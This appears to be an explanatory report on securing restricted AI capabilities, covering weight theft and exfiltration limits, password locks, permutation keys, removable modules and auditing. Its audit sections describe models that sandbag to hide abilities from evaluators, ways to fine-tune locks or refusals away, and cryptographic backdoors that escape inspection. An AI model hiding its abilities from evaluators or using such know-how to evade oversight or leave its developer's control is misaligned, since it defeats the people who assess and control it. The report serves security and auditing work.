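A stolen copy can also help someone attack the company's hosted service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. A thief with the actual model could practise jailbreaks on it in private, but would also need a copy of the classifiers to practise getting past them.

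### Locks in the weights

A prompt password gives the company little extra time after a theft, because fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations can restore many locked skills. Fine-tuning would also work on a password lock that makes the model imitate a weaker model. Abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse, wouldn't work on that lock because the model isn't refusing.

A permutation key could protect the restricted ability for longer if the company stores it separately from the weights. The evidence comes from attempts to recover invented biographies from a model with 180 million parameters. A thief may also have information that the attackers in those tests lacked, such as copies of the model saved before and after the developer taught it the restricted ability. Comparing those copies would reveal the swappable parts.

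Removing a module offers the best protection, because the stolen file never contained its weights. In Roland and colleagues' tests, models without a module resisted fine-tuning about as well as models trained on filtered data. But filtering can be weak when the filter is narrow. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) tested Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on related viruses, and it generalised to viruses that infect humans within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100 chip. They also found that filtering had not removed all of the knowledge, because they could extract some of it from the model's hidden layers.

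Evo 2 was still trained on a great deal of closely related DNA, so this is a harder test than removing a whole subject from a language model. Casper and colleagues conclude from several such studies that filtering out an entire field lasts better than filtering out a niche topic. Removing a module that covers all of virology should therefore be safer than removing one that covers a few dangerous viruses, but it would also remove more useful knowledge.

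Fine-tuning used to require some expertise, which protected companies from less skilled thieves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes experiments, also on Evo 2, in which AI models made it easier to get around a biological model's safeguards. GovAI thinks the fine-tuned Evo 2 poses little risk because other public models already outperform it, but someone who had stolen a more dangerous model could get the same help.

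### The thief chooses what to take

A company that serves an unlocked version to trusted users must keep it running somewhere, and a thief inside the company's network can look for it. A lock protects the company only if the thief can reach the locked copy but not the unlocked one.

Anthropic's public and restricted models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model, so a thief could take the full cyber and biology capabilities from a machine that serves the general public. OpenAI's specialised cyber models have their own weights. A thief who reached only the machines running its ordinary models would get a version more likely to refuse, but could then train the refusals away.

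With a permutation key, the machine serving authorised users has to run the weights in their rearranged order. A thief who copies the weights from that machine's memory gets a working model without needing the key. A service that uses removable modules has a similar problem if it keeps every module loaded and switches them on for each user. It could put the modules on separate machines for approved users, but would lose some of the savings from serving everyone with one deployment.

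Separation can still reduce the number of places that need the strictest protection. Suppose a company runs a model on 1,000 machines, and only 20 of them serve approved users. If the other 980 hold a copy without the module, a break-in at any of them would not expose the restricted knowledge. The company could then concentrate its guards and monitoring on the 20, and on the training servers and backups that also hold the full model.

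### Limits on outgoing data

A company can make weights slow to steal by limiting how much data leaves the building, because the weights are so large. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. El Feghali and colleagues calculated that a permutation key for a model of that size would need only about 266 KiB, roughly 735,000 times less.

The model's legitimate output is small too, because it consists of text. In a hypothetical example, a service for vetted users writes 10,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, and its hardware allows no more outgoing data than that:

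outgoing limit = 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 bytes per second

time to send the weights = 200,000,000,000 / 40,000 = 5,000,000 seconds ≈ 58 days

time to send the key = 272,000 / 40,000 ≈ 7 seconds

Using the whole limit would interrupt the service and attract attention, so the last column of the table assumes that the thief uses only 1% of it. The module is assumed to be about 6% of the model's size, as in the 800-million-parameter GRAM model.

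| What the thief sends out | Size | Using the whole limit | Using 1% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 200 GB | 58 days | 16 years |
| Removable module | 12 GB | 3.5 days | About a year |
| 1% adapter | 2 GB | 14 hours | 59 days |
| Permutation key | 272 KB | 7 seconds | 11 minutes |

The limit is much less useful for a busy public service. At a million tokens per second, the service would need 100 times the outgoing capacity, and a thief using all of it could copy out the weights in 14 hours. The thief could also store each weight in half a byte instead of two, which would cut the file to 50 gigabytes with some loss of quality.

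A thief might also smuggle out the weights by disguising pieces of them as ordinary answers. The LessWrong post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* inspired later work on checking whether outgoing answers are what the model would have written.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits would be very effective without getting in the way of legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt it. The calculation suggests that who is right depends on how much legitimate output the machines have to send.

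A stolen key is useless without the weights, so if the weights are private, a limit on outgoing data that stops a thief from copying them also makes stealing the key pointless. If the developer has published the weights, a thief needs only the key, which is so small that the limit does almost nothing to protect it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to define five levels of protection for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

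| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them freely |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
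| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

SL5's exception for production covers the machines that would serve vetted users. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that companies needed new hardware to run a public service at that level. It recommended developing devices like the tamper-resistant modules that banks use, but with an interface designed for machine learning.

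The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

RAND's security levels were designed for large files. RAND chose to focus on weights partly because a model's architecture is much harder to protect, since an engineer can memorise it. A permutation key for a large model is too long to memorise but small enough to email, so a company that relies on one needs to protect it by means other than slowing down transfers.

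### Encrypted memory

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them at that point too. A paper on confidential inference by Anthropic quotes the industry's definition, which is that the computation takes place in a hardware-based "Trusted Execution Environment" that can prove what it is running. In outline, it works as follows:

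1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. The protected chip sends a signed report of its hardware and the code it has loaded.
3. A separate server checks the report and releases the decryption key only if the company has approved that code.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and answers requests there.

A thief who copies the disk gets unreadable data, and the machine's administrator can't read the weights from its memory. The decryption key is even smaller than a permutation key, but staff never need to handle it.

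Confidential computing could keep a permutation key or module from leaking while in use, as long as the rearranged weights never leave the protected memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

Current chips have security gaps. *Security Architecture*, a document on the requirements for SL5, notes that commercial designs aren't meant to defend against physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on a separate processor instead of the AI chip. Existing systems also can't stop a thief from combining individually permitted operations to extract data. Encrypted memory doesn't protect the weights if the approved code has a flaw that exposes them.

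### How secure are the companies?

Public evidence suggests that the leading companies can stop ordinary criminals more reliably than they can stop the most capable states. A July 2026 RAND report on protecting the ideas behind AI models says that most frontier developers might already follow many of the measures at its lower security levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says these companies' current best practice falls short of SL5. The taskforce thinks they will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, and wants to prepare US companies to reach it within three to six months of deciding to.

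Ordinary data-centre standards don't fully cover the theft of model weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that they don't define model weights as critical data or provide a common vocabulary for reporting theft. It also found no points for inspecting traffic on the links between AI chips. In July, NIST published a draft analysis of these gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), with basic recommendations for closing them.

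Two incidents in October 2026 raised concerns about security at OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company found any loss of weights. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

In the other case, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but not weights, source code or conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

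These findings are mildly reassuring about the weights, but they come from the companies themselves. They are less reassuring about small secrets. If an employee had included a password or permutation key in one of those internal messages, an intruder could have taken it without accessing the servers that hold the weights.

Complete models have also leaked before. RAND cited models from Meta and Mistral, and counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

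### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights by training another model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Greenblatt's group made their strong coding model this way. The copy learns to imitate those answers, so it may lack abilities they don't demonstrate.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July.

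Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Neither account includes a measurement of how good the models would have been without distillation.

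Both gates and locks are vulnerable to distillation, because a trusted user gets full answers and can save them. Those answers also make a stolen password-locked model easier to unlock, because they can serve as the good examples a thief needs to fine-tune it.

Replacing a missing module would take more text. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the 500,000 tokens that Roland and colleagues gave their attacker equal 250 answers, which an approved user could collect in a few days. The 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks equal 150,000 answers. At 100 answers a day, one account would need about four years to collect them, but 100 accounts could do it in 15 days. Nobody has tested whether such answers would restore a module as well as research papers would.

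A company can slow this down by limiting how many answers each account receives, which RAND includes in SL3. It can also watch for groups of accounts that send similar questions, or give customers only finished results, as Anthropic does with its code-scanning product. None of these measures works against a user who runs published weights privately with a valid permutation key.

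## What can an auditor check?

An auditor can measure how well a barrier resists a particular attack. If the company hosts the model, the auditor can also check which accounts used a restricted capability and what they asked for. Neither check can prove that a model has no hidden abilities, because a model with a good lock looks like a weaker model to an auditor without the key.

Testing whether a safeguard resists attack and checking how a company manages access are separate audits, and a company could pass one and fail the other. For example, a lock might resist every attack while an approved customer uses the key to write ransomware. A company might also keep perfect records of its filter even though the filter doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model.

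### Testing a weight-level lock

The experiments on modules and keys suggest the following procedure:

1. Test the public version of the model on the restricted subject, then test the unlocked version on the same questions. The difference is the ability that the lock should be hiding. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as underperforming only if the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant on 100 questions.
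2. Fine-tune the public version on a stated amount of text about the subject. Roland and colleagues gave every method the same budget and kept the version with the lowest error, as a careful attacker would.
3. Give the same fine-tuning to a reference model that never learned the subject.
4. Compare the two results.

For a budget of b tokens,

leak(b) = locked model's score after b − reference model's score after b

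Suppose fine-tuning raises a locked model's score from 20% to 45%. If the reference model goes from 20% to 44%, nearly all the improvement is new learning. If the reference model reaches only 25%, about 20 points came from ability already in the locked model's weights.

A pass means the public file gave this attacker no measurable advantage at this budget. Ten times as much text might still produce a leak, and so might a cleverer attack. A failure is more conclusive, since one working attack is enough to show that the lock leaks. Auditors should therefore report the budget with the result, and repeat the test at several budgets if they can.

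The reference model is the expensive part. For a model with removable modules, it would need its own pre-training run on filtered data. For a permutation-keyed model, the developer could more cheaply use a copy saved before the model learned the restricted material, as El Feghali and colleagues did in their test. But the saved copy and the keyed model together reveal which weights the key moves, so the auditor would be another person who could leak that information.

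### Sixteen versions of one model

A four-module model has 16 versions, and a fault could appear in only one of them. The main results of Roland and colleagues cover six of the 16.

| Modules switched on | Number of versions | Covered by the main results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes |
| One | 4 | Yes |
| Two | 6 | No |
| Three | 4 | No |
| All four | 1 | Yes |

An auditor may not need to test all 16 versions. Eight of them lack the virology module, and the one with the other three modules on is the most likely to leak, because what the model learned about neighbouring subjects might help it with virology. Roland and colleagues suspect that this kind of transfer improved their model's performance on the subjects it kept. Testing the four versions that each lack one module would therefore cover the most likely failures, as long as adding a module never makes a leak smaller. The published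 results don't include those four versions.

The shortcut becomes more useful as the number of modules grows. Roland and colleagues also trained small models with up to 20 modules on children's stories. A model with 20 modules has more than a million possible versions, but only 20 of them lack exactly one module. Models with more modules were modestly better at the topics they were supposed to lack.

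Permutation keys create fewer versions if each tier includes the ones below it. A model with three keys then has only four intended versions, counting the public one.

### When a lock misleads the evaluator

Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a lock hides a capability from the testers, the developer may choose safeguards that are too weak for the unlocked model.

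A company might deliberately hide a model's abilities from an auditor. Roger argued in *Password-locked models* that stricter regulation would give AI companies a reason to play down their models' abilities. An auditor who can only send prompts couldn't measure a model built to fool the test. Using the same service as the company's staff wouldn't help, because only the staff would know the password. A model's abilities could also be hidden by accident. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model may quietly underperform after a failed attempt at unlearning or after training that removes only open refusals.

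Auditors can fine-tune a password-locked model before testing it to reveal hidden capabilities, but this may not work against a permutation key. El Feghali's group fine-tuned the public arrangement and recovered none of the held-back biographies. This was evidence that the lock worked, but an evaluator running the same test without the key would have concluded that the model had never learned the biographies.

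The better a lock resists outsiders, the more an evaluator needs the key to assess the model accurately. An evaluator who received only two keys to a three-key model would miss whatever the third one unlocks, and would need the training records to learn that the third key exists.

Roger suggested testing evaluation teams too, by occasionally giving them a locked model without telling them it is locked and checking whether they estimate its real ability correctly.

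### Two blind tests

Taylor and colleagues ran two tests of this kind, in which one team built the models and another audited them without knowing which were underperforming. In a practice round with five simple models, the auditors had 40 person-hours and missed one of the two underperforming models.

In the harder second round, the builders gave some models distracting habits to make honest ones look suspicious. The auditors had the weights of all five models and 160 person-hours to examine them without training them. They then had another 80 hours in which they could fine-tune each model on up to 16 worked examples per test. The percentages are the auditors' confidence that a model was hiding an ability.

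| Model | How it behaved | Hiding an ability? | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Imitated a smaller model on many tasks | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Overused double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Switched languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Was a small model padded to look larger | No | 95% | 95% |

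Before fine-tuning, the auditors were right only about Oak, and they wrongly named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. After fine-tuning, they were right about Cedar and Maple but now wrong about Oak, so they still misjudged three of the five models.

A lock can depend on a detail as small as indentation. The model Oak underperformed when its list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation, and two-space indentation unlocked it. The auditors ran out of time before they could fine-tune Oak on a hacking challenge, which later analysis suggested would have exposed the lock.

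The single worked example that unlocked Cedar and Oak also raised the scores of some models that had never been locked, so a higher score doesn't prove that a developer hid something. Auditors who only want to know what a model can do can still report the higher score. Taylor's group had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

### Traces of narrow training

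Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces in a model's activations, even when the model is reading about something else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to read them. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a model from before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

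difference = activations after fine-tuning − activations before

They then translated these averages into words, which often revealed the subject. They also added the differences back into the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing. One model had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers added the difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about how to bake a cake.

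The team tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Compared with agents that could only send prompts, an AI agent with these clues did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

An auditor could use this method to look for signs of a lock, but none of the 33 models was password-locked. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, which Taylor's auditors weren't allowed to use. A developer who wanted to hide a lock could mix ordinary text into the training data, which removed most of the trace in the experiments.

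This method might detect little in the public arrangement of a permutation-keyed model, because it relies on ordinary text and the training penalises changes to how that arrangement handles such text. The model's weights may still reveal some of the parts that the key moves.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptography limits what any inspection can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let someone with a secret key control a model's output. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could sell applicants a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

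One of their methods uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature s:

output = the key holder's choice, if s is a valid signature of m

output = the original model's answer, otherwise

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that can be added to any classifier and is triggered by inputs containing a valid digital signature. An auditor who can only submit inputs has practically no chance of triggering it, because that would require forging a signature. An auditor who can read the model's weights and code might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

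Their other method hides the backdoor from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It works only for networks with a single hidden layer, in which the developer sets the first layer's weights at random and trains the rest. A dishonest developer draws those random weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, and adding the secret to an input reverses the model's decision. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can distinguish such a network from one built honestly.

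Two papers have since extended this to larger networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) does so for pre-trained image classifiers, which lose 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Its backdoor lets the key holder find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell a backdoored network from a clean one. An earlier construction covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical.

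These proofs show that some keyed behaviour can escape every efficient test, but not that all hidden behaviour can, or that any existing lock on a language model does. The four constructions are for classifiers and deep networks. Their backdoors reverse a decision or make two inputs look alike, which is much simpler than hiding a working knowledge of virology.

Password locks are weaker than cryptographic backdoors in one respect. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that a developer teaches a model only through labelled training examples. An auditor with the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule for which inputs count as triggers. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the developer couldn't have taught it to the model this way.

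In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule worked for the attacker, but the auditor could reconstruct it. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance. This doesn't solve the problem of detecting a password, because an auditor who doesn't suspect one is unlikely to have examples of prompts that contain it. The proof also doesn't cover permutation keys, because the developer uses the key itself during training rather than teaching it through labels.

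If inspecting the finished model isn't enough, an auditor can try to verify how the developer trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the developer could prove mathematically that it followed an agreed procedure with random numbers from a source the auditor trusts. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training, so it is unrealistic for a large commercial model. It would be easier for the developer to let auditors examine its code and training records, but they would have to trust that the records were complete.

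### Auditing a hosted service

An outside auditor needs the company's records to check a serving-time gate. A useful log links each request to an account, its access tier, the model that answered, the filter's scores and what the service did next. The auditor can then check whether accounts used only the models they had permission to use, whether revoked logins stopped working and how quickly staff reviewed flagged accounts.

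Reviewing a sample of flagged accounts can show whether the company treats honest users fairly, but it can't show how much misuse the filter missed. Reading ordinary traffic at random doesn't help much either. In the earlier hypothetical service, five malicious requests slip past the filter each day among about ten million, or one in two million. If an auditor reads n requests, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)ⁿ

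For a 95% chance, n has to be about six million.

A much easier test is to send malicious requests through test accounts and record which ones the filters catch and which ones lead to a review. If the service caught 95 of 100 planted requests, the true rate for similar requests would probably be between 89% and 98%. Real attackers may use methods the auditor didn't think of, so the usefulness of the result depends on how closely the planted requests resemble real attacks.

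Some customers use services that keep no data, which leaves an auditor little to examine. OpenAI may place limits on its permissive cyber models in such cases. These limits are sensible but aren't a firm rule, so an auditor would have to look at individual agreements to find out who received an exception.

How long a company keeps its data also matters. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule for business customers, the original conversations may be gone if someone discovers an attack two months later.

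### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, outside evaluators gained more access to the leading AI companies and more freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already described outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about its models' abilities and safeguards.

In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such a statement is useful because readers can't judge the importance of a passage they can't see.

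METR also reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to point out where its conclusions depended on evidence that the public couldn't see.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June was less independent (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR used both through an API. If Roger's argument applies here, that kind of access can't rule out a hidden lock.

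Both companies then moved towards permanent access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

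| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Two versions of the model through an API | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
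| Four groups at OpenAI, November | Within a scope agreed with each group | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

These are improvements, because a company can no longer block an unwelcome report by withholding approval. But an evaluator working inside a company doesn't necessarily examine its access controls. METR's pilot assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working within the companies, not what approved customers did with a cyber model. Checking that would require evaluators to read customer logs, and customers may object to sharing unrepaired flaws or their clients' code with another organisation.

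### Keys used offline

When users run published weights privately with a permutation key, the developer can log who downloaded the key and when, but not what they did with it. An auditor at the developer's office could check very little beyond the list of approved users and the results of attacks on the lock.

This privacy is the main attraction for some users. El Feghali and colleagues want organisations that handle sensitive data to be able to run models themselves. A hospital or security firm could log how its staff use the unlocked model and show the log to an auditor, but anyone who controls the machine can turn off logging before misusing the key.

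## Can the two approaches be combined?

A service can check a user's credential and run only the removable modules that the account's permissions cover. An outsider who gets past the filters would then reach a model that lacks most of the restricted knowledge. Researchers have tested the main parts of this design, but only in separate experiments.

In outline, the combined system handles a request as follows:

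1. The user signs in, and the service looks up which restricted subjects the account may use.
2. The service switches on the modules for those subjects. The others stay off, or are missing from that machine altogether.
3. The model answers, and a classifier screens the exchange, with looser settings for the approved subjects.
4. The log records the account, the filter's scores and the modules that ran.

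### Wybitul's proposal

In 2025, Wybitul proposed a version in which the model's own activity triggers the credential check. Experts in each field would first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, then choose a credential for each. His example is pathogen biology:

| Risk | Example | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool | Identity check |
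| High | Features of viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

Existing safety rules mostly list whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse for this purpose. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and operating special equipment. Experts would rate each piece of knowledge by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lists the ingredients of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves.

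The response would depend on the risk and the system's confidence. If an answer clearly fell into a restricted category, the service would refuse and name the credential the user needed. In a borderline case, it might answer but keep a fuller log. Wybitul argues that this can help users but not hurt them if the company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse. Requiring credentials for questions that are now open would burden honest users. He estimates that checking every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries.

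The system also has to recognise the category. Wybitul considers three ways to do this. He thinks the first, a separate model for each level of access, would take too many models. The second is an outside classifier, which may be weaker than the model it monitors. The third is a model with an expert module for each category. The developer would unlearn the restricted subjects from a base model, then train a new model to imitate it, using gradient routing to put each subject into its own module. The new model would also learn to activate a module only when that subject was needed.

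When a user asked about virology, the model would activate its virology module, and software outside the model would detect this and check the user's credentials. If the user lacked the right credential, the software would stop the answer. An attacker could try to disguise the question so that the module stayed off, but the model would then lack the knowledge to answer it.

### Which parts have support

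Wybitul called the module idea entirely theoretical in 2025. Later work supports some of it:

| Part of the proposal | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Credentials that unlock dual-use answers | In commercial use for cybersecurity and biology |
| Knowledge confined to a module | GRAM, in models of up to 5 billion parameters |
| A credential that controls whether a module runs | Tested on two models, with modules for using software tools |
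| A module that the model activates by itself, triggering the check | None from these experiments |

GRAM doesn't test the last part, because the operator decides which modules run, not the model.

The self-activating module has two possible weaknesses. First, an attacker who keeps the module inactive to avoid the alarm loses access to its knowledge only if that knowledge is stored nowhere else, but GRAM's shared weights also learned some virology. Second, a module that can be partly active, as GRAM's can, might respond to wording that activates it enough to be useful but too little to set off the alarm. A gate with only "on" and "off" would avoid this second weakness.

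Checking the credential first is simpler because the service doesn't have to recognise the subject of a question. But an unapproved virologist may get a poor answer without learning that a better one is available.

### A module controlled by the login

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, built a module that runs only for approved requests. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many layers in this type of model contain a pool of small blocks called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Huang and Singh froze the model, added 16 private experts to each of two layers, and trained only the new experts, using examples of software tool use.

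The service adds a mask to the router's scores before the router chooses:

masked score = router's score + mask

The mask is 0 for experts that the request may use and −∞ for the rest, so the router can never pick a forbidden expert. The permission comes from the account's record, which the prompt can't change. If the record is missing or malformed, the service denies access.

Huang and Singh tested 64 scenarios, including prompts that imitated system messages and batches that mixed approved and unapproved requests. In the 96 events where the service should have denied access, no private expert ran. Separate monitoring code attached to the experts counted 11,616 inputs, the same number that the service's log recorded.

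They also put an adapter of the same size behind an ordinary software switch. The adapter still ran 1,225 times when it should have been off, compared with about 2.9 million times when it was on. This was a small failure in one implementation, but it is a good reason for operators to count how often an adapter actually runs.

A module can also influence an answer without running. Services save intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice, and results from an approved request could carry restricted information into an unapproved one. Huang and Singh labelled each saved result with the permission in force when it was made, and did not allow it to be reused under a different permission.

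The private experts raised the model's score on one test of tool use from 50.7% to 72%, but made almost no difference on another. The underlying model could already use tools, so the experiment shows that a login can control access to a module, but not how much the model can do without that module. GRAM provides evidence on the second question but didn't include a login system.

### AdapterSwap and Locket

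Developers can build the same kind of system with less training by adding adapters to a finished model. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each group of documents with its own access rules. For each question, a retrieval program ranks the adapters by relevance and skips any the user isn't permitted to use. In their example, a hospital's cardiologist and a finance employee both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on patient records, and the finance employee's draws on payroll and supply costs.

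They tested four models on documents from 21 websites, treating each site as a restricted group. Each model read the first half of a document and predicted the second. The table gives the perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction error. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

| Model | With access | Without access |
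|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

Part of the difference may come from using the wrong adapter, because the service attached the next most relevant adapter when it withheld the right one. Even with full access, the retrieval program ranked the right adapter first only 69% to 81% of the time. The adapters had also been trained on these documents ten times, so the test measured recall more than skill.

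Locket's adapters do the opposite and make the model refuse. He and colleagues trained each one by looking for changes in the model's internal activity that would weaken the refusal, then teaching the adapter to refuse despite them. When they simply added several adapters together, the model began refusing permitted requests too, sometimes just repeating "Sorry". They fixed this by limiting the combined adapter's strength in each layer:

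final adapter = combined adapter × min(1, limit / combined strength)

Strength here means the most the adapter can stretch any input. The limit is the strength of the strongest single adapter, multiplied by a setting between 0 and 1. With this limit, the main test models refused every request for a locked subject and lost at most 7 percentage points on the subjects left open. Attaching an adapter took about a second, and the service needs to do it only once per session.

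An operator using AdapterSwap withholds the adapters and could publish the base model, as long as the base model doesn't already contain the restricted knowledge, whereas an operator using Locket has to withhold the base model because it contains every locked ability. If an adapter doesn't load, an AdapterSwap user loses access to that adapter's knowledge, but a Locket user gets the unlocked model. AdapterSwap's arrangement is therefore safer for dangerous subjects.

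*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes an unrelated system that is also named LOCKET. It has one adapter per access tier, and a small trained network selects the adapter based on a secret token. The permission check therefore relies partly on a learned component, a design that Huang and Singh avoided.

### Three cases

The best combination depends on who runs the model. The table compares three situations.

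| Situation | Main controls | Adversary stopped | Adversary not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model for the public and a few biology laboratories | Virology module for vetted accounts only, classifiers, logs | Outside user with an ordinary account | User of a laboratory's stolen account |
| Security team with its own machines | Vetting before delivery, protected hardware, local logs | Outsider who copies the encrypted files | Malicious team member |
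| Open-weight release | Module deleted before release | Downloader with little training text | Downloader with a lot of training text |

The combined design works best for a hosted model that serves the public and a few laboratories. Leakage to ordinary users should be low if most of the virology is in the module. A user who gets past the classifier would still have to supply the missing material in the prompt, where the service might notice it. An auditor can attack the public version and then check the logs for any unapproved account that ran the module. Key management is easy because the company can cancel a laboratory's login. The company should keep the module off the machines that serve the public, to limit what a thief could take.

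A security team may need to run the model on its own machines because it handles client code that can't leave its network. The developer would lose all control of a complete model if it handed one over, so it would want the model to run on protected hardware. In a design by NVIDIA, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights on the customer's premises, and the customer decides what data goes in, where the answers go and what may be logged.

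The developer could include a classifier in the approved software. It could also require the decryption key to be renewed regularly, which would let it revoke access. An auditor could confirm which software was running, but would need the team's logs to see how the team used the model. Leakage is hardest to control here, because team members are allowed to use the cyber capability and the developer can't watch them. A team member could also physically attack the protected chips.

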